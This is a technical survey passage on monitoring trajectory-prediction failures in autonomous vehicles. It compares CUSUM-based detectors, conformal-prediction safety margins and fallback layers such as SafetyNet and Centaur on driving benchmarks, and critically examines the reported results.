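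Mode-Aware CUSUM assigns each new error to the mode more likely to have produced it. It keeps a separate sum S for each mode and updates only the one for the current mode, using that mode's own distribution as f₀. The threshold also depends on the mode, through the spread σ of its last 50 errors:

threshold = (2/d²) × log((1 − β)/α), where d = rσ

Here α and β are target rates for false alarms and missed detections, and r is a tuning constant for each mode. The monitor then smooths the threshold over time. The threshold formula is best seen as a rule of thumb, because dividing by d²/2 turns an amount of evidence into a number of steps, so the e^h guarantee does not carry over directly. The threshold also falls to a quarter when the spread doubles, so more erratic errors make the monitor more sensitive. Guo and Su refer to a companion paper for formal guarantees when the modes switch.

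They compared the average delay, in steps, with that of ordinary CUSUM on simulated error sequences:

| How the mode changes | Ordinary CUSUM | Mode-Aware CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Independently at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| With a probability that depends on the current mode | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| In an arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 |

Guo and Su consider the last two rows closest to real driving. In the third row, the mean time between false alarms also rose, from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. At ten checks a second, that is still more than one false alarm every four minutes on average, which is much too often for a taxi that slows down at every alarm.

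On GRIP++, the AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for ordinary CUSUM and 0.78 for the density model of Wiederer and colleagues. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over detection rates, was only 0.11, up from 0.05. Unfamiliar scenes were rare in this test, so most alarms were false despite the high AUROC.

Mode-Aware CUSUM takes 5.1 milliseconds per step, including the forecast, compared with 38.7 for a deep ensemble. Its main weakness is probably that it infers the mode from the same errors it checks. If the errors in an unfamiliar scene resemble those in ordinary dense traffic, the monitor will assign them to the high mode and treat them as mostly normal.

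### DC-MMD: allowing for errors that come in runs

Forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future, so their errors are far from independent. A busy but familiar junction can produce a run of large errors that raises S just as a real change would. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches between low and high with fixed probabilities and each mode has its own distribution of errors. The fitted probability of a switch was 0.15 to 0.32 per step on highways and 0.50 to 0.91 in cities.

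Their detector, DC-MMD, doesn't need f₁. It works on blocks of 50 errors and pairs each error with the one before it. The pairs preserve information about order. For example, the sequences low-low-high-high and low-high-low-high contain the same errors but different pairs. DC-MMD then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the block's pairs and pairs from familiar driving. This distance is large when the pairs within each set resemble one another more than they resemble pairs in the other set. DC-MMD subtracts a fixed offset from the distance and adds the result to a running sum that, as in CUSUM, cannot fall below zero.

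Guo and Su adapt two guarantees from earlier work. The worst-case average delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold b, and the mean time to a false alarm is at least m·e^(qb), where m is the block length and q is a positive constant. They give no value for q, so an engineer cannot use the formula alone to find the threshold that gives an hour between false alarms. An exponential guarantee of this kind also requires the sum to drift downward in familiar traffic. Guo and Su set the offset to the average distance of familiar blocks, which produces no downward drift, so a vehicle would need a somewhat larger offset.

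The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar cases:

| Detector | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model (Wiederer and colleagues) | 0.74 (57%) | 0.69 (65%) | 0.62 (73%) |
| CUSUM with full error distributions | 0.85 (41%) | 0.79 (48%) | 0.73 (56%) |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 (36%) | 0.82 (43%) | 0.77 (51%) |
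| DC-MMD | 0.93 (24%) | 0.89 (31%) | 0.84 (39%) |

DC-MMD also had the shortest delay in the main comparison, at 17.5 steps against 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. When the size of the shift was unknown, it did no better than CUSUM with a well-chosen κ (16.7 steps against 16.4), but it does not require choosing κ.

These delays are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how a car would perform. The published algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, which does not fit an average worst-case delay of 17 steps. A sliding window, mentioned in a note on the computation required, may explain the difference. Guo and Su give the mean time to a false alarm as "about 2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in their Mode-Aware CUSUM results, false alarms came about every 100 steps.

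### Gradients instead of errors

The gradient-based detector of De Vita and colleagues tests its forecasts on the path a vehicle has already driven, so it does not have to wait to see where the vehicle goes next. On the Shifts benchmark, the gradient of the training loss (how strongly the forecast error would change the network) detected new scenes far better than the loss itself. The loss had an AUROC of only 51%, close to chance, so a CUSUM test on it would have had almost no signal to accumulate.

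De Vita and colleagues also removed certain manoeuvres from the training data in a second dataset, Argoverse, and tested whether the detector recognised them as new. Its AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best of three standard methods. But unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts, and results varied between runs. The researchers suspect that training did not converge properly after they removed so many paths. The reversal is a serious problem because a vehicle must be set in advance to treat either high or low scores as the warning sign.

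The detector did better in a simple driving simulator, where it monitored a planner trained by trial and error. One second before a collision, its score separated 1,000 crashes from 1,000 safe trips with an AUROC of 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. The best alternatives reached 67.9% and 91.1%. De Vita and colleagues did not measure how often the detector would raise false alarms over hours of driving.

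### Late alarms and harmless errors

Monitoring forecast errors can reveal a problem only after the forecasts have started to go wrong. The delays above also leave out the time needed to measure an error. In the nuScenes tests, each forecast covers 12 steps at the dataset's two labelled frames a second, so its average displacement error can't be fully computed until six seconds have passed. A monitor could score just the first second of each forecast, but errors are usually smaller there. These methods therefore suit lasting conditions, such as snow or an unfamiliar city, better than sudden events, such as a child running into the road. They also don't work on an empty road, where there are no other vehicles' paths to check.

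A large error may also be harmless. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that the predictor expects to stay in its lane. The mistake is dangerous if the car turns into the automated vehicle's lane, but if it turns the other way, the forecast may be just as wrong without putting anyone at risk. The paper's monitor therefore uses the planner's cost function, which can rise, for example, as other vehicles get closer. It computes this cost for many sampled futures and raises an alarm if the actual cost ranks near the top. Both the false alarm rate and the miss rate can be bounded without calibration data, but the two bounds add up to one, so only one can be low.

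Another limitation of CUSUM is that it will eventually raise a false alarm, however high the threshold. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses monitors that limit the probability of ever raising one, however long they run. Some of these rank each new score against all earlier ones. After a shift, scores from the unfamiliar situation gradually accumulate among the earlier ones, so a monitor that is slow to detect the shift can come to treat that situation as normal.

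The evidence for CUSUM and its successors also comes mostly from artificial shifts. In the DC-MMD tests, Guo and Su used a method designed to make predictors fail. It moved recorded positions by about half a metre on average, and the mean error rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. Such tests measure how quickly a monitor detects a sharp rise in error, but not whether real unfamiliar roads produce one. Artificial shifts may also be easier to detect than real ones. The density model of Wiederer and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 in the Mode-Aware CUSUM tests but only 0.57 on Shifts, although the predictors also differed.

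None of these CUSUM studies tested what a car should do after an alarm. Guo and Su leave fallback manoeuvres to future work, and braking is not obviously a safe default. Guo and colleagues describe a car that brakes suddenly because it wrongly expects a neighbouring vehicle to enter its lane, and the vehicle behind may then hit it.

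## Safety margins from conformal prediction

A planner can allow for forecast errors without waiting for an alarm by keeping a margin around every forecast position. Conformal prediction computes how large that margin must be using only the predictor's past errors. It therefore works with any predictor, and the errors don't have to follow any known distribution. The same method can set thresholds for perception monitors and intervals around traffic forecasts.

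### From past errors to a radius

Suppose a predictor forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. An engineer takes 99 calibration scenes not used in training and measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions in each. If the permitted miss rate is 5%, the radius of the safety margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. If that error is 1.8 metres, a circle with that radius around the next forecast will contain the pedestrian with a probability of at least 95%.

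The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The pedestrian is inside the circle if the rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. A poor predictor has the same guarantee as a good one, but its circle is larger.

For n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the radius is the pth smallest error, where

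p = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If p is greater than n, the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore requires at least 1/δ − 1 scenes, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. With exactly 999 scenes at the 0.1% rate, the radius is the largest error in the set, so a single unusual scene can determine it.

A plan has to avoid the pedestrian at every step, and small miss rates add up. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the miss rates at each step, so the simplest remedy is to divide the permitted rate by the number of steps. If the permitted rate is 5% over 20 steps, each step is allowed 0.25%, which raises the minimum number of calibration scenes from 19 to 399 and makes the circles larger. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the same bound for miss rates that differ between steps.

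In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each scene a single score, which avoids dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps. They divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step and use the largest result as the score. Nineteen scenes are then enough for a 5% miss rate over the whole trip.

### Planning around the circles

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines these circles with model predictive control, in which a vehicle plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. If the vehicle must stay half a metre from pedestrians and the circle's radius is 1.8 metres, the planner keeps 2.3 metres from each forecast position, so the true distance is at least half a metre whenever the pedestrian is inside the circle. The paper's theorem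 assumes that the planner finds such a plan at every step and does not cover what the vehicle should do if it can't.

They first tested the planner with three pedestrians simulated by ORCA, a program in which walkers avoid one another. They used 2,000 calibration scenes and allowed a 5% miss rate over 20 steps. The pedestrians stayed inside the circles throughout 498 of 500 test scenes (99.6%). This is well above the required 95%, which suggests that dividing the miss rate made the circles larger than necessary.

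The second test put a car at a CARLA junction with four pedestrians for 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps. With 1,500 calibration scenes, dividing 5% by 60 would have set every radius to the largest recorded error. Lindemann and colleagues divided by 30 instead, which gives the second largest. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. This is a good result, but the theorem does not strictly cover it, because the smaller radii guarantee only that the miss rate over 60 steps is at most 10%. The planner could also break the distance limit at a penalty, so it always found a plan.

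### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the calibration scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If this holds, the chance of a miss is at most δ on average over possible new scenes and calibration sets. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal regions for robot control, states that its guarantee is not conditional on a particular scene.

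A high average over all scenes can hide frequent errors in a small, dangerous group of them. Suppose 95% of scenes involve straight driving and 5% involve turns. If the circles are right in 98% of the straight scenes but only 38% of the turns, they are still right in 95% of scenes overall.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so the circles from a single set can fall short of the target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on nuScenes with a simple predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. Across 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 trajectories each, the circles contained the true position six seconds ahead 90.1% of the time on average, against a target of 90%, but only 55% of the sets reached the target. A small increase in the average radius, from 24.0 to 24.8 metres,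 raised that share to 89%.

### Unfamiliar scenes and drivers who react

Exchangeability fails when a vehicle meets kinds of scenes that are missing or too rare in its calibration set. In the same nuScenes study, circles calibrated on straight driving contained only 66.9% of turning vehicles, again against a target of 90%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, with 90% of errors below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. However, the predictor assumed constant speed rather than learning from local driving, so a learned predictor could lose more accuracy in a new city.

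Engineers can calibrate separately for each type of scene. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), for example, compares conformal regions for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. But each type then needs enough calibration scenes of its own, and the vehicle has to recognise which type of scene it is in, neither of which is possible for situations that nobody anticipated.

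Exchangeability can also fail on familiar roads because other people react to the vehicle. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle's actions don't change how pedestrians move, but a pedestrian may stop when a car comes close. If the planner uses wider margins, the car may hesitate more and other drivers may go first, so the calibration errors will have been measured on behaviour that no longer occurs. Collecting new errors with the new planner changes the margins again, which changes people's behaviour again.

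Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, handles this loop by recalibrating as the controller changes, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three road users, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also updates the policy in rounds, and keeps a safety guarantee by bounding how much each update can change other people's behaviour. This bound is hard to verify on a public road, where an impatient driver might react strongly to a small change in the car's driving.

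### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dispense with exchangeability by adjusting the regions during operation. The method replaces the fixed miss rate δ with a working rate δₜ, which it updates after each forecast:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises the rate by 0.025 points, so 19 successes offset one miss.

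Over T forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ), where δ₁ is the initial working rate. This bound holds for any shift, however large or sudden. With the values above and an initial working rate of 5%, the bound is 191/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 forecasts, or about 32 minutes at ten a second. A larger γ shortens this time but makes the regions fluctuate more.

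The guarantee applies only to the average over time. It would still hold if the car's prediction regions missed every pedestrian for three seconds of each minute and covered them all for the other 57. Eleven misses in a row push the working rate below zero, which makes the region infinite, so the planner has nowhere to move the car.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used this method in a planner and tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. Their system can measure the error of a three-second forecast only after three seconds, a delay that also limits monitors of forecast errors. Their theorem covers forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, they treat the delayed errors as a reasonable guide.

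### Margins for a bounded shift

Shift-robust methods widen the regions in advance, by an amount that depends on how different the new conditions could be. One version assumes that errors grow by at most η metres, except in a share ρ of cases, where they may grow by any amount. The engineer calibrates for a miss rate of about δ − ρ instead of δ and adds η to the radius. For example, if δ is 10% and ρ is 5%, the radius is roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration errors plus η. If ρ is as large as δ, no finite radius can guarantee a miss rate of δ.

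For the turning vehicles in nuScenes, setting η = 5 metres and ρ = 5% raised coverage from 66.9% to 90.5% but also increased the radius from 20.3 to 30.2 metres. A stricter version that guards against an unlucky calibration set reached 96.9% coverage with a radius of 36.7 metres. A planner could hardly drive in a city with circles this large, although a better predictor would shrink them. *A Unified Perspective* notes that all such methods need the size of the shift as an input, and it leaves estimating that size from data as an open problem.

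Prashar's master's thesis at TU Delft tries to estimate the shift while driving. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, first checks whether another vehicle's recent forecast errors are unusually large. If they are, the planner widens the region around that vehicle. To decide by how much, it assumes that the vehicle's errors grow as the distance d between the two vehicles shrinks:

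new error = calibration error / (1 − 0.2 exp(−d²/128))

At eight metres, the formula makes errors 14% larger, and the increase can never exceed 25%. The planner uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of enlarged errors differs from the original, then computes a region valid for any shift up to that size. The guarantee therefore depends on the formula being right, and the true shift may be far larger if a driver responds by swerving across the lane.

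Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a simulator whose vehicles react to one another, on 100 scenes from nuScenes. To create unfamiliar behaviour, he varied the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles every four seconds. The target coverage was 80%.

| Margin | Coverage | Average region size | Average minimum distance | Time steps in collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
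| Fixed, without allowance for a shift | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Widened after unusual errors | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Always set for a large shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

The planner with the widest margins had the best coverage but the highest failure rate. Although its forecasts were reliable, its margins often left no free path when there were vehicles on both sides, and it drove off the road. Widening the regions selectively worked better, but coverage was still slightly below the target, and a failure rate of 16% is far too high for a real vehicle.

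Rahaman and colleagues estimate the shift from a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for each value of this quantity. The planner calibrates on these synthetic errors and adds a margin for the gap between synthetic and real ones. In ten shifted ORCA environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training, the method kept coverage at the 90% target with almost no collisions. Coverage fell below the target when the planner calibrated on a fixed dataset or used synthetic errors without the extra margin. Estimating the gap still requires some real data from the new conditions or similar ones, so the method suits a gradual change in traffic better than an unprecedented event.

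### Calibrating the chosen plan

Circles around every road user can make a planner more cautious than it needs to be, because many forecast errors have no effect on its path. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) instead calibrates the clearance of the chosen path, which is the path's smallest distance to any other road user over four seconds. The score is the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance. The method computes a conformal correction q from these scores and certifies a plan if its predicted clearance is at least q.

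The experiments used 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore in the nuPlan dataset, half for calibration and half for testing. One version of the method predicts clearance from a single forecast. The other samples many possible futures and averages the clearance over the worst 10% of them.

| Clearance from | Permitted miss rate | Correction q | Plans with a certificate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
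| Single forecast | 10% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 10% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Single forecast | 5% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 5% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

Using the worst futures makes the forecast itself more cautious, by an amount that can vary with the scene, whereas q is the same for every scene. It also makes q depend less on the city. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, q ranged from 0.15 to 2.70 metres with a single forecast but only from 0.02 to 0.24 metres with the worst futures.

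The 5% limit applies to the share of all drives in which a plan gets a certificate and then has a collision. If only 40.7% of plans get a certificate, up to 12% of the certified plans could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee, although the test found just one such case in 150 drives. The other road users in the test followed their recorded paths and could not react to the plan, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving. Even in the best case, about one plan in eight had no certificate, and a car that slowed down each time would be frustrating to ride in.

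*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses conformal regions only while the situation seems familiar and otherwise switches to a safe fallback controller, so it does not need one margin for all conditions. But it relies on an ensemble to detect unfamiliar situations, and ensembles did this poorly in the Shifts tests.

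## What a fallback layer gains and costs: SafetyNet and Centaur

A fallback layer gives the car another path when the planner's path is rejected. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used hand-written rules both to reject paths and to choose replacements, and cut simulated collisions by 95%. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested a fallback with eight combinations of planner and the alarm that triggers the fallback. In all eight, the fallback lowered the driving score by a quarter or more.

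### The checks in SafetyNet

Vitelli and colleagues, who worked in Toyota's self-driving division, trained their planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A fallback layer tests every path that the planner proposes:

- It compares the path's acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and steering changes with limits from vehicle tests.
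- It rejects paths that run a red light or a stop sign, violate someone's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- It compares the path with forecasts of where other road users will be, and rejects it if they would overlap or come too close in distance or time.

If a path fails any check, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold the car's speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and, of those that pass, picks the one closest to the planner's original path. The paper does not specify what happens if no alternative passes the checks.

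The design follows the Simplex architecture. Its collision check is only as reliable as the forecasts, and the design doesn't measure how unfamiliar a scene is. If the planner had learned to obey the officer waving it through the red light, the layer would reject the planner's path for running the light and keep the car waiting. If the light were green and the officer's palm were raised, a path through the junction would pass every check unless it came too close to the officer.

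### Fewer collisions, more hesitation

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on 80 hours of other recordings, cut into 25-second scenes. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid a collision. The table lists events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
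| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

"Collision" here includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road edge. A passive event means the car fell behind the recorded human driver while going more than 5 metres per second slower. The layer removed 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added 63 passive events, so it was worth having unless a passive event is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a collision. But slow driving is probably more harmful than it appears in the simulator, because the vehicles behind are programmed to brake in time.

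Many of the planner's faults were simple. It cut corners, treated large vehicles such as buses as if they were the size of cars, and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. Geometric checks catch such faults well in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. With the fallback layer, even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions, though the layer was presumably doing much of the driving in those cases.

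The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, but that figure does not show how many interventions were necessary. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, which would produce only about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

In simulation, the layer still missed some failures. In one scene, the planner drove close to the line between opposing lanes, which the checks allowed. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path could not keep a comfortable distance from it. Vitelli and colleagues attribute such cases to the layer setting no minimum distance from lane boundaries and not fully allowing for uncertainty in the forecasts. Accepting a path can therefore use up the room that a later fallback needs. Planners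 can address this by ensuring in advance that a fallback remains feasible.

### Cluster Entropy

Centaur has no hand-written checks and instead measures how widely the planner's preferences are spread over different directions. Its main planner, Hydra-MDP, predicts a score for each of 8,192 fixed paths and drives the best one. Many of these paths are nearly identical, so a spread over individual paths would look large even on a straight road. Sima and colleagues therefore group them:

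1. Draw 100 candidates from the list, favouring paths that score well on average over many scenes.
2. Choose five of these as anchors: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign each candidate to its nearest anchor and add up the predicted scores in each cluster.
4. Divide each sum by the total, which gives five shares p, and compute the Cluster Entropy H = −Σ p ln p.

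H is zero if one cluster has the entire score and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five have equal shares. The alarm threshold is about 0.8, half of that maximum. Here are two scenes with invented sums:

| Scene | Sharp left | Slight left | Forward | Slight right | Sharp right | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Roundabout | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.18 |

On the straight road, the forward cluster has a share of 80% and contributes 0.8 × ln 1.25, or about 0.18. The other four clusters have 5% each and contribute 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 each. The total of 0.78 is just below the threshold. At the roundabout, two directions have nearly equal shares, and the alarm goes off.

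A high Cluster Entropy does not necessarily indicate danger, because the planner may be undecided between two safe directions. The measure can also miss dangerous uncertainty. Its clusters separate directions rather than speeds, so it may be low when the planner is undecided between stopping and driving straight on, which is the choice at the officer's junction.

### How well the alarm detects failures

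Sima and colleagues tested the measure on the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. It has about 12,000 real test scenes, selected to exclude those in which holding speed and heading works well. The planner proposes a four-second path for each scene, which receives a score from 0 to 100%:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes the score zero. Progress is measured relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.

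If a score of zero counts as a failure, Cluster Entropy detected 62.8% of failures, and three other uncertainty measures detected between 41.3% and 62.5%. Cluster Entropy's accuracy was 73.6%, lower than the 84.4% for never raising an alarm. These figures imply that it raised an alarm in about 24% of scenes without a failure and about 30% of all scenes. Roughly two out of three alarms were false.

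The 15.6% failure rate behind these figures is inconsistent with the planner's average score of 90.3. If 15.6% of scenes scored zero, the average could not exceed 84.4. Judging by the planner's collision and road scores, at most about 4% did. The detection rate may therefore have been measured on a different set of scenes or with a different definition of failure.

### Replacing the path or updating the planner

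For the fallback, Sima and colleagues ranked the 8,192 paths by their average score over many scenes and kept the top 20. After an alarm, the car takes the one closest to the planner's choice, without checking that path against the current scene.

Centaur's preferred alternative is test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights while it is in use. The system computes how a small change in each weight would affect Cluster Entropy, averages this over the last four frames, and makes one small update to lower the entropy. The update changes only the part of the network that scores paths. At one roundabout, Hydra-MDP picked a slight left turn into oncoming traffic because that path scored far better than its neighbours. After the update, it picked a slight right.

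| Response | Uncertainty measure | No collision | On the road | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Fallback | Best of four | 99.6 | 99.4 | 13.2 | 65.9 |
| Fallback | Cluster Entropy | 99.7 | 99.5 | 8.2 | 64.2 |
| Test-time training | Cluster Entropy | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

(The formula applies to each scene separately, so, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns, the averages in the other columns do not yield the overall score.)

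Test-time training achieved most of the fallback's safety gain with almost no loss of progress. It also raised the score on 229 especially difficult scenes from 56.5 to 74.1, but on the 11 of these that required yielding, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered little. Over three training runs, Cluster Entropy averaged 92.1 and a similar measure, Semantic Entropy, averaged 91.9, a difference within the variation between runs.

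An alarm can also be used to choose when to update the planner. With Semantic Entropy, updating only in uncertain scenes scored 91.3, compared with 91.8 for updating in every scene, and reduced average computing time from 312 to 280 milliseconds. But lowering entropy makes a planner more decisive, not necessarily more correct. In one failure that Sima and colleagues show, the planner was already confident in a bad path and the update did not change its choice.

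### Why the two results differ

SafetyNet and Centaur have very different fallbacks. SafetyNet builds its replacement paths for the current lanes and checks each one, so the car can often keep moving. Centaur's 20 paths have to be reasonable in almost any scene, so they tend to be short and slow.

Centaur's fallback also took over in far more than the roughly 30% of scenes where the detection results imply an alarm. Average progress fell by 78 points, and no scene can lose more than 100, so the fallback must have replaced the path in at least 78% of scenes. The published 26-point loss in overall score therefore reflects near-constant use of the fallback. If it had replaced the path only in the 30% of scenes with alarms, and each of those scores had dropped from the average of 90 to 58, the overall loss would have been about 10 points.

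The planners also differed in how much a fallback could improve them. SafetyNet's planner had a simulated collision about every 11 miles, so even crude rules could help a lot. On NAVSIM, Hydra-MDP scored less than five points below the human drivers. Rules were hard for learned planners to beat when SafetyNet was published and for some years afterwards. *Diffusion-ES* (2024) lists closed-loop scores of 50 to 72 for three learned planners and 92 for a rule-based one.

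Vitelli and colleagues counted passive driving separately from collisions, while NAVSIM combines progress and safety in one score. Where progress was possible, a car that stands still safely and comfortably scores 7/12, or 58.3%. Centaur's fallback scores of 63 to 66 are only slightly higher.

### What NAVSIM leaves out

In NAVSIM, the planner produces a path only once per scene, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The benchmark also ignores some collisions in which the car is not at fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. If the car stops abruptly on a fast road and the vehicle behind hits it, the score may not change. The near-perfect collision scores of Centaur's fallback can therefore show that it avoids the planner's original mistakes, but not that its stops were safe.

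The same design can exaggerate the harm of a brief false alarm. A real car replans many times a second and could resume its trip almost at once, but in NAVSIM the slow path lasts the full four seconds.

Rankings on NAVSIM largely carry over to closed-loop tests. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eight planners' published results on NAVSIM with those on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because the scoring rules they used report slowness separately from the main score. Because the study compares whole planners, it also doesn't show how adding a fallback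 to one of them would affect its closed-loop performance.

### When falling back is worth it

Suppose that, given the monitor's signal, the planner's path will fail with probability p. A failure costs L, and falling back costs c, including any new risk it creates. Continuing has an expected cost of pL, so the car should fall back when pL > c, or

p > c / L

NAVSIM's scores imply a threshold for falling back. A scene without a failure scores about 94 on average, a failure scores 0, and standing still safely scores 58. Stopping therefore loses 36 points and a failure loses 94, so stopping raises the expected score only when the probability of failure is above 38%. After a Cluster Entropy alarm, that probability is about 32% if 15.6% of all scenes are failures, and about 10% if only 4% are. Either way, stopping at every alarm would probably lower the average score, even though the alarms contain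 information.

On a real road, failures are much rarer but cost far more. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 would end in a crash and that the monitor has the same error rates as Cluster Entropy. The probability of a crash is then about 0.26% after an alarm and 0.05% without one. Now take two invented pairs of costs:

- Slowing down on a quiet street costs 1 and a crash costs 1,000. The threshold is 0.1%, so the car should slow down when the alarm sounds.
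- Stopping in a motorway lane costs 10 and a crash again costs 1,000. The threshold is 1%, so the car should keep going despite the alarm.

The cost of 10 could be 1 for the delay plus 9 for a 0.9% chance that another vehicle hits the stopped car. This stop would be justified only if the monitor were about ten times as likely to raise an alarm before a crash as in an acceptable situation. Cluster Entropy is about 2.6 times as likely. A vehicle with several fallbacks therefore needs a separate threshold for each, and the thresholds should depend on the road.

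### Searching for a better path

Several methods from 2026 look for a better path instead of falling back to a cautious one. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, which leaves the planner's weights unchanged. TOAD samples 64 variations of the planned acceleration and turning, scores the resulting paths with a learned scorer, and draws new samples around the best eight. It usually repeats this five times, then returns the higher-scoring of the result and the original path. The search itself adds as little as 1.9 milliseconds.

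TOAD raised the average NAVSIM score of all seven planners tested, for example from 88.1 to 92.2 for DiffusionDrive. For the three planners examined in detail, it also made results worse in 18–28% of scenes, and much worse in 2–4%. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, it improved the driving score on scenes from three datasets and slightly lowered it on scenes from a fourth.

The search can also find paths that the scorer wrongly rates highly. On a harder version of NAVSIM, one planner's score dropped from 54.6 to 24.7 when Xu and colleagues used a scorer trained to rate only a fixed list of paths. The score recovered to 54.2 when they stopped the search if the scorer's confidence dropped and kept the original path unless the planner's own scorer also rated the new one higher.

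*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds this caution into its search, which in its later stages replaces the current path only if two scorers both predict an improvement. On average, it rescued 51% of the scenes in which the original planner scored zero, but the share of zero scores fell only from 1.63% to 1.13%, which implies about two new failures for every five rescued scenes. Its best average NAVSIM score, 95.54, is higher than that of the human drivers, so these averages now leave little room to distinguish the best planners. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed but changes the set of candidate paths. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* (ICLR 2026) searches for recovery manoeuvres in a learned model of the world when the planner begins to fail.

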